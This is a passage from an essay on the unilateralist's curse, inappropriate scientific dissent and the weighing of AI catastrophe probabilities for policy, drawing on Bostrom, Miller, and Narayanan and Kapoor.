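Independent errors make a majority more reliable, but they make the curse worse because here the most optimistic member decides. If the ten people always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful action would be only 5%. The curse also applies when any member can block something good, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

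Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. Another is for each person to estimate the action's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic member of the group. In one of their models, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. If four people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

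The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". If the ten people vote, the chance that more than half of them err is about 3 in a million. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the risk from 40% to 5%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, so that they could first discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

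It is less clear who should vote. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could act may favour going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the project would affect.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They admit that it is "not at all clear" whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, but suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

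The objection to deferring to the group is strongest when most people are slow to recognise a good idea. If each of ten people has a 40% chance of recognising that an action is beneficial, at least one will act 99% of the time, but a majority will approve it only 17% of the time. The case for deferring is therefore strongest when a mistake would be severe and impossible to undo.

### Trials on oneself and advice to the public

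A dissenter can reasonably try something even if she thinks it probably won't work, provided that the possible harm is small and anyone else involved agrees. When Barry Marshall swallowed bacteria to test his theory of ulcers, he took most of the risk himself, and he could treat the infection with antibiotics. Yudkowsky could have taken down his light bulbs if they hadn't helped his wife.

Public advice is different because a mistake can harm other people. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, based public health policy on Peter Duesberg's claim that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Patients who had never chosen to rely on that claim risked losing treatment that could save their lives.

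Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, considers a scientific dissent inappropriate if it meets any of three conditions:

1. People developed it, or turned it into policy, through a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying.
2. Accepting it would distribute the risks of error unjustly.
3. Its supporters use standards of evidence that can't support meaningful conclusions or that rule out unwelcome results.

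As an example of the third condition, Miller describes an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybugs. After eight days almost all had died. In a second experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

The second condition grew out of an earlier account by Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner. Their account fits the tobacco industry well, because companies that disputed the link between smoking and cancer kept their profits while the public faced the danger. It fits less well for people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who oppose vaccines, because they threaten drug companies' profits. Miller therefore asks whether the distribution of risk is just, regardless of who benefits.

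One objection is that an unjust distribution of risk doesn't make a claim false. Miller replies that scientists make value judgements throughout their research, for example when they decide how much evidence to require, so bad judgements can undermine their conclusions. This reply is convincing if the judgement affected the research. If the injustice would arise only when someone acted on the result, it is a reason not to act on the dissent, but scientists could still be right to study the dissenting claim.

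Applying the condition can also require knowing who is right. Some people who denied that HIV causes AIDS believed that the treatments caused AIDS, so they saw treating patients as the unjust risk. Miller would judge the risks by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, here the medical consensus. A dissenter therefore can't justify endangering other people just by assuming her theory is correct.

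### Precautions against AI catastrophe

A government could accept the sceptics' probabilities of AI catastrophe and still have a strong reason to pay for some precautions. In a world of about eight billion people, the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would save an expected 3 million. Even at 0.01%, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate, it would save about 80,000.

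Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would have drastic implications for policy. They think this is why governments should ask where such figures come from, and they find every possible source inadequate:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier ones, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
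- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and how governments will respond to it.
- **Judgement.** In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

A forecaster's record can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. It would take roughly 100 million forecasts to tell them apart by one common scoring rule, and about a trillion by another. They conclude that governments can't justify burdensome restrictions by citing such estimates to people who reasonably reject them.

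In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two researchers argue that AI will probably transform society over decades, as electricity did. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to restrict who can build powerful AI. In the 2024 essay, they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Resilience may not be enough in that case, because it helps little against a disaster that nobody survives.

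A government that refuses to state a probability also still has to judge it. Suppose a restriction would do 99 times as much good if the danger is real as it would do harm if the danger isn't. A government that rejects the restriction is in effect betting that the probability of the danger being real is below 1%.

Another reader raised a better objection to using these figures, which is that a probability of catastrophe doesn't measure how much a particular policy would reduce it. Companies already try to make AI controllable because customers want that, so nobody knows what would happen without precautions. My estimate of 3 million lives saved depends entirely on assuming that the precaution removes a tenth of the risk.

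Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a policy on the difference between a 3% risk and a 5% risk. A government can instead check whether its decision would change as the risk varies between, say, 0.1% and 10%. Cheap measures such as safety testing may be worthwhile across that whole range. A long halt to AI development might be worthwhile only near the top of it, so anyone who proposes a halt needs a much stronger case.

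### Who acts on a dissent about AI

Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can study the danger, publish her reasons and campaign for a treaty without imposing her belief on anyone. If she sabotaged a data centre, she would be acting alone and harming others because of a view that most experts reject. If 1,000 people shared her belief and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that sabotage was justified, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would make that mistake.

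A company that built a system most experts thought dangerous would also be acting on a dissent, and people who had no say would share the risk. Suppose ten companies could build such a system, and it really is too dangerous to build. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one builds it. If the prospect of profit raises each company's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one builds it rises to about 89%.

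This doesn't make all AI development a dissent. Researchers who give a 10% chance of eventual disaster haven't said that the next model is dangerous, and delay does harm too, for example to patients whom AI might help cure. But where most experts consider a particular system dangerous, a company should have to persuade people outside the industry before building it. A vote among AI companies wouldn't be enough, because people who think such systems are too dangerous to build are less likely to run such a company.
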